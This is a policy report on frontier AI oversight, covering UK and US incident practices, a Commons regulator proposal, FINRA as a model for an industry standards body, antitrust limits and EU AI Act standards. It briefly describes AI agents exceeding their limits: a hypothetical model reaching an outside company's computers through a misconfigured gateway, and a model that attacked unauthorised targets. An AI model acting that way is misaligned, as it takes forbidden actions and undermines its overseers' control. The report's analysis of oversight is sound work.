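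The American practices followed four days after AISI's paper and deal with incidents during training and testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their central definition. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker tricked the agent into taking such actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the agent counts as instructed, and the case is an ordinary security incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have.

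Suppose a developer is testing Heron, the invented model, in a closed network and has told it to find flaws in one practice server. Heron finds a misconfigured gateway and uses it to reach an outside company's computers. Under the ten practices, the developer should already have limited Heron to an approved list of connections and planted "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. The developer should now shut Heron down, preserve the model and the test environment for investigators, and check that the monitors and shut-off mechanisms work before restarting anything. Finally, it should report the incident to CAISSI and the NSA and tell the public as early as feasible, although reporting to CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

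These practices are specific enough for an auditor to check. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, because a training run or test should start only if the company's senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practices set no pass mark that could show the leaders were wrong.

AISI will soon take a larger role in writing standards. It will publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. One of his aims is for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that AISI had warned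 him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this.

A G20 agreement would require the support of the United States, where Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Countries may find it easier to agree on testing methods than on limits. AISI and its counterparts already meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which discussed best practice in Seoul in July. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur, so a common method would help the companies too. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

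### The Commons committee's proposal for a regulator

In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns.

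The committee found ten gaps, listed in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They cover all four of the jobs involved in keeping a safety standard:

| Job | Gaps in the British system |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the standard | No definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds; weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment; too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release |
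| Running the tests | No legal power to get access to models; no compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before a high-risk release |
| Checking compliance | No independent verification of developers' claims; no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Enforcing the standard | No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and release; weak rules on liability and compensation |

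Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would give them technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

The plan separates political judgement from technical judgement, but setting the pass mark requires both. Ministers can decide that a model must not give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but someone then has to turn "substantial" into a number, such as the doubling in Heron's rule. Ministers are unlikely to have the expertise, so in practice AISI might set much of the standard through its advice. If so, a law should specify who approves the number and who can change it.

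Some supporters of regulation would give AISI the enforcement powers as well. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on the Labour-supporting website LabourList, calls AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because it already has the expertise. A second body would need its own experts to understand AISI's evidence, and both countries' institutes already compete for the same few people. An advantage of the committee's separation, however, is that a developer could discuss a weakness with AISI's researchers without showing it directly to the officials who might ban its model. How much this helps depends on what AISI would have to pass on to those officials.

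The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. By December 2025 it had not introduced a bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

So far ministers have offered narrower changes, which Narayan proposed in October as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords. The amendments would deal with the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators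 of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not on the companies whose models caused it.

### Whether a testing body needs powers

The voluntary arrangement has led developers to fix flaws. According to an article from CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 before its release in 2025 that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. The article's author holds a policy fellowship from Google, whose models AISI tests, but developers' documents also credit AISI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and neither lists any from CAISI. This may mean that CAISI found fewer, but developers choose what to include, and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

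Companies that cooperate get skilled testing, some of which draws on secret intelligence, and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their voluntary work with the two institutes, and Whittaker summarised these accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. If the testers could block a release, companies might hand over only what the law required. A statute written in 2024 would probably have covered finished models and missed the internal monitors that AISI was testing two years later.

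A body without regulatory powers can also change its tests more easily, as Euro NCAP does. AISI could move from chat questions to simulated networks without having to give developers notice, because its results don't determine whether a model may go on sale.

However, voluntary testing works best with developers that already take safety seriously. A company that expects bad results can decline, delay or offer an older version, and the public may never learn of it. If a company with no agreement makes an open-weight model, testers may have to wait until its release, when the model can no longer be recalled. Even a cooperative developer decides for itself how to respond to a finding. For example, AISI couldn't require OpenAI to act on its report that Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than earlier models.

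The Commons committee lists access to models and the ability to halt a release as separate gaps in AISI's powers, and a law could give AISI access while leaving release decisions to developers. Such a law would require developers to let AISI test every frontier model before offering it in Britain and to publish a response to its findings. AISI would still be free to revise its tests, because a bad result would carry no automatic penalty. A developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing access, but it could still publicly decline to act on the findings.

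Such a law would have been less useful in September. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it can't easily compel a company in California to share a model that it hasn't offered there, least of all against the wishes of the US government. The company could also release the model elsewhere first, and a dangerous open-weight model would reach Britain anyway. American law could apply directly to most of the leading developers, but the American testers have less money and no basis in statute, and the administration has stopped them from publishing.

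## FINRA and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) explains. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been working on one, but their reported plan leaves out the government supervisor.

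### How FINRA works

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close.

In the mid-2020s FINRA had about 4,000 staff, who supervised roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It spends more than $1 billion a year and gets most of that from fees on its members. As a private employer, it can pay more than the government. Its policy is to keep fines out of its ordinary operating budget, so that examiners don't have to punish firms to cover salaries.

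The board usually has 22 governors: the chief executive, ten people from the industry and eleven public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to brokers. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and some of those seats belong to small firms. FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry ones. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations assessment by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, suggests that this majority may not be enough. It describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

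The SEC inspects FINRA and can rewrite its rules and remove its officers. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### One rule, from proposal to approval

In May 2019 FINRA published a draft of Rule 4111, which covers firms that keep hiring brokers with bad records, and gave the public two months to comment. Under the rule, FINRA counts problems at each firm once a year in six categories, including complaints against its brokers and the number of brokers who came from expelled firms. It compares the counts with thresholds that depend on the firm's size, and looks more closely at any firm that exceeds enough of them. The firm can argue its case, and it has one chance to get back under the thresholds by dismissing brokers. FINRA can then label the firm "restricted" and make it set aside money that it can't withdraw without permission.

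FINRA filed a revised version with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC published it on 4 December and opened its own comment period. The law gives the SEC 45 days from publication to decide, which it can extend to as many as 240 days if it wants to hear more argument. It approved the rule, with amendments, on 30 July 2021, after 238 days. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022, 32 months after the first draft.

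An AI body that replaced its tests every three months would have done so ten times in those 32 months. But FINRA can make some changes faster. New fees and interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. Similarly, an agency could approve an AI body's pass mark and method of choosing tests, and let the body replace individual questions without further approval. The agency would still have to check the results afterwards, because new questions can change which models pass, as they did in AIR-BENCH Live.

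### The Alpine Securities case

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for offences that included misusing customers' money and charging some of them $5,000 a month to keep an account. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and opened a faster case, in which any expulsion would take effect immediately. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without government control.

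In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington issued a preliminary ruling that barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't put a firm out of business before any government official has looked at the case. It let FINRA continue its hearing and did not accept Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's existence, though one of the three judges would have gone further. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

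A body whose failing grade immediately kept an AI model off the American market could face the same objection. Congress could deal with it by giving an agency a few weeks to confirm or reverse the grade. But the agency would need experts who could understand the evidence, so an industry body would not save the government from having to hire them.

### FINRA's record

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an assessment in Fortune, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerages that fund it at the expense of investors. Whistleblowers have said that FINRA does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. He says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to obey the rules properly.

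Rule 4111 is a useful test of these complaints because FINRA wrote it to deal with the worst firms. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the rule's first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG works for law firms in securities disputes and had only public information. Some firms may also have avoided the label by dismissing brokers, which was partly the rule's purpose. Even so, zero is surprisingly low for a rule that took 32 months to make.

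Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The group expects a FINRA for AI with no agency overseeing it to be even weaker. It is harder to show that a government agency would have policed the same brokers better. The SEC, for example, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated warnings.

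### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body with federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be "substantial" to attract good researchers and pay for computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis said in an interview that independent members would be a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, but the essay doesn't say this.

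At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as deception and attempts to bypass safety restrictions. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with anything that affected national security. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass before their developers could offer them in the United States. Developers would also work with the body on serious flaws that emerged after release. If the danger became great enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

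The phrase "up to 30 days" is ambiguous. Kahn takes it to mean at least 30 days, but a developer that handed over its model a week before release could claim to have complied. Even 30 days is short for a study like the one in the Heron example, in which testers have to recruit and observe 120 novices. Like Heron's rule, a review before release would miss breaches by models still in development, such as the breach at Hugging Face.

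Hassabis suggests updating the tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and retiring the saturated ones. Developers would help write the tests until the body could produce secret tests of its own. If a new edition came out every 91 days and each review took 30 days, the tests would change during about one review in three, so the body would have to say in advance which edition counts.

The body would also decide which models are covered. A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain levels on a set of benchmarks, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. All other models would be exempt, which protects start-ups and universities. But the body would keep updating those levels, so a model could be exempt despite scoring higher than one that had needed a review. Suppose the cut-off on a biology benchmark is 80 when Heron scores 81 and therefore needs a review.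 A year later, the best models score 95 and the body raises the cut-off to 90. A small company then releases Finch, an open-weight model that scores 85. Finch is exempt, although its weights cannot be recalled once released.

Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, today's hacking abilities, and worse biological and nuclear threats, could be available in open-source models beyond any government's control. If he is right, the body should test models like Finch. It could avoid the gap by setting a fixed danger level for each hazard, alongside the moving definition of the frontier, and reviewing models that meet either one. More small developers would then need a review, so the exemption would help them less.

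### What Amodei and Altman wanted

About a month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency would have the power to block the release of a dangerous model from its first day of operation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Financial Times that he wanted something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Under his plan, the United States would lead an international forum that set safety standards and certified companies and countries. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

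All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and they disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. Amodei gave that power to the government immediately, while Hassabis gave it to an industry-funded body, and only once the tests had been shown to work. Altman's version has the widest reach, since a national regulator can do little about a dangerous model developed abroad and never sold in its market, but it also needs the most governments to agree.

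The proposals became more demanding during the autumn. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, in which he asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The wait would cover use inside the company, which Hassabis's review before release would not. The same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies having to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Amodei and Altman both pointed to their own recent decisions to hold back models, according to Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026).

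A company may ask for weaker rules in private than in public. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let developers pay their own evaluators. Critics thought it set the standard for blocking a dangerous model so high that no official would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

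### From a White House draft to an industry plan

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's essay, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred its proposal to direct government control.

Three days later, a Bloomberg article reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was already considering an independent regulator of this kind. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have supervised the new body. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also oversees one for futures dealers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory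 Commission oversees the body that writes reliability rules for the power grid. Congress passed a law to allow each of these arrangements. An executive order could probably have set up a voluntary AI body, but it couldn't have given the SEC the power over AI developers that it has over brokers.

The White House drafted an order but never issued it. The draft didn't win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had objected. Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

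A working group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already met several times since July, according to etnet's Hong Kong report *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said that the leading developers had to create a standards body even if the government didn't back it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* made the talks public in September. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

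The name and most of the details come from a single article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the longest summary of that article. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do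 it all.

The group was also drawing up lists of possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of CAISI were possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the lists. According to 李, Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. If so, he has ties both to a company SAFA would set standards for and to the government's own testers. With so few experts available, SAFA would probably have trouble finding advisers without such ties.

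### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The 308-word accord is voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026). Under its terms, each company should monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify safety, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

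AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord doesn't name any auditors, set deadlines or penalise companies that ignore it. AI Central is a newsletter that regards the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out rivals, but the accord is short enough to check these gaps easily. *Incumbent Advantage* also argues that the signatories already did everything the accord asks for. This slightly overstates the case, because an outside auditor who examines the whole company does more than the evaluators whom developers invite to test particular models.

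Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a regulator, signed the accord, probably because it required so little of them. It doesn't specify what an auditor should measure or what result would be bad enough to stop a release. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom.

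SAFA could supply part of what is missing, because its incident rules and list of qualified auditors would support outside audits. The accord also mentions that its measures may one day become law. If Congress wrote such a law, it might well borrow from the standards companies were already using, so SAFA's founders could end up drafting parts of it.

### Where the plan stands

By early December 2026, SAFA still appeared to be only a plan. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body. The rest, including the name, duties and launch date, comes from a report based on unnamed sources, which Stan notes The Next Web could not verify. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas under discussion. A Ya Libnan article from the same day reported no new laws and no real enforcement since September.

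### Money, expertise and speed

An industry body could have far more money than the government's testers. If six developers each paid $50 million a year, it would have $300 million, about 20 times CAISI's highest estimated budget for 2026. It could also pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, so any serious testing body will have to recruit from them.

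SAFA would depend on very few funders, though. FINRA has thousands of members, which can't legally stay in business without paying. If one of six equal contributors left SAFA after a bad result, SAFA would lose a sixth of its budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year contracts that tie together a company's funding and SAFA's access to its models, including those used only internally, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either one.

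They would go further and keep industry money out of standard-setting altogether. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. This looks affordable, since writing a standard costs much less than running large tests on frontier models. It would also protect the pass mark, where a developer's influence could do the most damage. SAFA, as reported, would instead have developers set up the body that writes the standards.

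Supporters also claim that SAFA would be fast. Robinson says that the time between model generations is now measured in weeks, and Congress has passed nothing. But FINRA's history doesn't show that self-regulation is fast. Rule 4111 spent about 18 months inside FINRA before the SEC received it. SAFA could move faster mainly because it would lack the checks on FINRA. It wouldn't have to convince an agency, and it would have no legal duty to consult anyone.

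Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model for AI, but thinks a similar body may be the closest thing to a regulator that the Trump administration will accept. A voluntary body could at least find out which tests work before a law makes them compulsory, which is a good reason to start one, provided that it publishes enough for outsiders to judge the tests.

### Self-policing

Several critics told journalists that AI companies can't regulate themselves. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that most technology vendors lack the capacity to do it and that conflicts of interest were inevitable. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) makes a narrower argument. Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that self-regulatory bodies can be useful in a limited role, with a public regulator above them.

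The narrower argument is more convincing. A common standard would at least stop each developer from choosing a threshold that suits its own next model. But when all of them find a threshold inconvenient, a body they control can lower it for everyone. A single company that weakens its framework looks bad beside its rivals, as Google DeepMind and xAI did. If every company weakened its standards together, outsiders would have no stricter company to compare them with.

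A voluntary body also has trouble with companies that don't join. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research group, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory. Hassabis gave no date, only the condition that the tests be "effective and robust". Someone has to decide when the tests meet that condition, and a developer that doesn't want compulsory testing has a reason to keep finding faults in them.

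Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the science is ready for any pass-or-fail test. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day. This certificate would remain valid after the tests changed, which would help developers plan. But a company with excellent procedures can produce a dangerous model, so for the worst hazards the body would also need to set a limit on the model itself.

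They also think governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to treat an industry-funded American body as an international authority, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments. Kahn thinks access to the American market could give such a body worldwide influence anyway, much as many countries' drug regulators follow the US Food and Drug Administration. Neither approach would cover a model that a government built for its own military and never sold.

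### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who would write them. Cohere has reasons to dislike a strict common standard, since it competes with these companies and had the lowest score in the study of twelve safety frameworks. But Gomez could still be right about the process, because three companies designed SAFA in private and its membership rules were undecided as of September.

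Sacks made a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan. He wrote that large developers can spread the cost of audits and assessments over one family of models, while companies that make many small custom models can't. His objection applies more to a rule for all models than to one for frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can probably afford to have it tested. 李 reports that SAFA wasn't expected to cover Meta or most open-source developers in its first round, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

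Open-weight developers have a harder problem than the cost, because they can't add filters and monitor accounts after a failed test, as closed developers can. A standard that counted such safeguards in a model's favour would therefore fail many open models with the same underlying abilities as closed ones. This is reasonable for a model that can help make a pathogen, but for milder hazards it might amount to closed developers banning their cheapest competitors. The open-source representatives on Hassabis's board would be there partly to object to this.

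### Antitrust limits on joint standards

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Courts usually accept joint safety standards that help competition more than they harm it, but failures at standards bodies have led to large damages.

In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used American safety code and to vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic pipe. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against that company. In 1982 the court had held an engineering society liable because volunteers with ties to a dominant manufacturer used the society's boiler code to make a rival's device look unsafe. SAFA and its founders would risk similar liability if the founders' employees wrote tests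 that rivals' models then failed.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down carries more antitrust risk than an agreement to test their models together. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models "because racing is unsafe" would be making a similar argument.

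FINRA has some protection from antitrust liability because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. SAFA would have no such supervisor. The White House's request that the companies agree on standards probably wouldn't help them in court either, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials didn't excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

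The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, may also be interested. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. The commission's investigation of AI companies, made public on 30 September, is a separate matter and concerns how they disclose and contain incidents.

The companies can reduce the risk. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards body may have to pay if it is open, balances the interests involved and allows appeals, but the law does not protect the companies that take part. SAFA could admit rivals and independent experts, publish its reasons, and let each developer decide for itself whether to release a model. A common form for reporting incidents would then carry little risk. The companies would be much safer coordinating a slowdown if Congress granted them an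 exemption.

### What SAFA would lack

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis in law | Federal securities law | None at first; legal force later | None |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who must take part | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Volunteers, later every developer offering a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
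| Who approves its rules | SEC, after public comment | Not specified | Not reported |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Majority independent | Candidates for senior posts under discussion |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once the tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC and the courts | Not specified | Not reported |

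FINRA also enforces laws that Congress wrote, so its examiners can check a broker's conduct against federal rules on fraud whether or not the industry agrees with them. Ramzanali and Lenhart think FINRA works only because of these laws and SEC supervision. SAFA could apply only its own standards and the developers' earlier promises, and no federal law defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

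The body that writes reliability standards for the North American power grid relied on voluntary compliance for almost 40 years. Utilities set it up in 1968, three years after a blackout in the north-east. In August 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, which led Congress to pass a law in 2005 that gave the standards legal force under a federal regulator. The first binding standards took effect in 2007.

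## The European Union's code of practice and harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out companies' duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to other documents. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can follow harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in less than ten months. The first harmonised standard took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect, and the EU postponed some provisions of the Act, partly because the other standards were also late.

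### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products through laws that set "essential requirements" and standards that supply the measurements and methods. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards for AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The public can comment on each draft during an enquiry, and the national bodies then normally vote on it. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

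A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. Officials must accept that its product meets the parts of the law the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then prove by other means that it complies.

EN 18286 was the first standard to gain this status under the AI Act, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. It covers Article 17, which requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. If a company follows EN 18286 when it makes a program for screening job applicants, an inspector who thinks the procedures are inadequate has to show that they break Article 17. But EN 18286 doesn't help the company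 if the inspector finds biased training data, because a different standard covers data quality.

None of this yet applies to frontier models. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which providers could rely on instead of the code of practice, but the Commission's request doesn't include any.

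### Late standards and a late change of dates

CEN and CENELEC had until August 2025 to finish the harmonised standards, which would have given companies a year to prepare before most of the high-risk duties began. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026. By October the two bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to start.

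Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to complex work, scarce resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. The Act also contains requirements that no international standard covered. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that had seemed to meet Article 17, because it was based on a different idea of risk. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

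CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took that October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a standard went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Leaving comments for the next version also means that a company may build its procedures around an edition that the drafters already plan to replace.

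EN 18286 was about to enter its public enquiry when the bodies announced these measures. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, a year after the announcement and 14 months after the original deadline. It covers only one of the ten areas, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything".

By then the EU had moved the deadlines. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators attributed the change to delays in producing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates.

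| Who has to comply | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makers of AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Makers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

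The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group's duties would have begun. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on 7 May, after talks failed in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Companies therefore had less than three months' notice that the deadline would probably move. Those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, which left them worse off than those that had counted on a delay.

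The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Companies would have been more sure of having something to work from, but they wouldn't have known exactly when the duties would begin. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. If the remaining standards are delayed again, companies will have to comply by those dates without an agreed way to do it. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, though the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

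The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring program sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the main rules for years.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled out a pause at the time but proposed the delay in November. That month 127 organisations, including consumer, digital rights and labour groups, opposed the wider package of changes to digital law that contained the delay. They saw the package as a historic rollback of people's rights.

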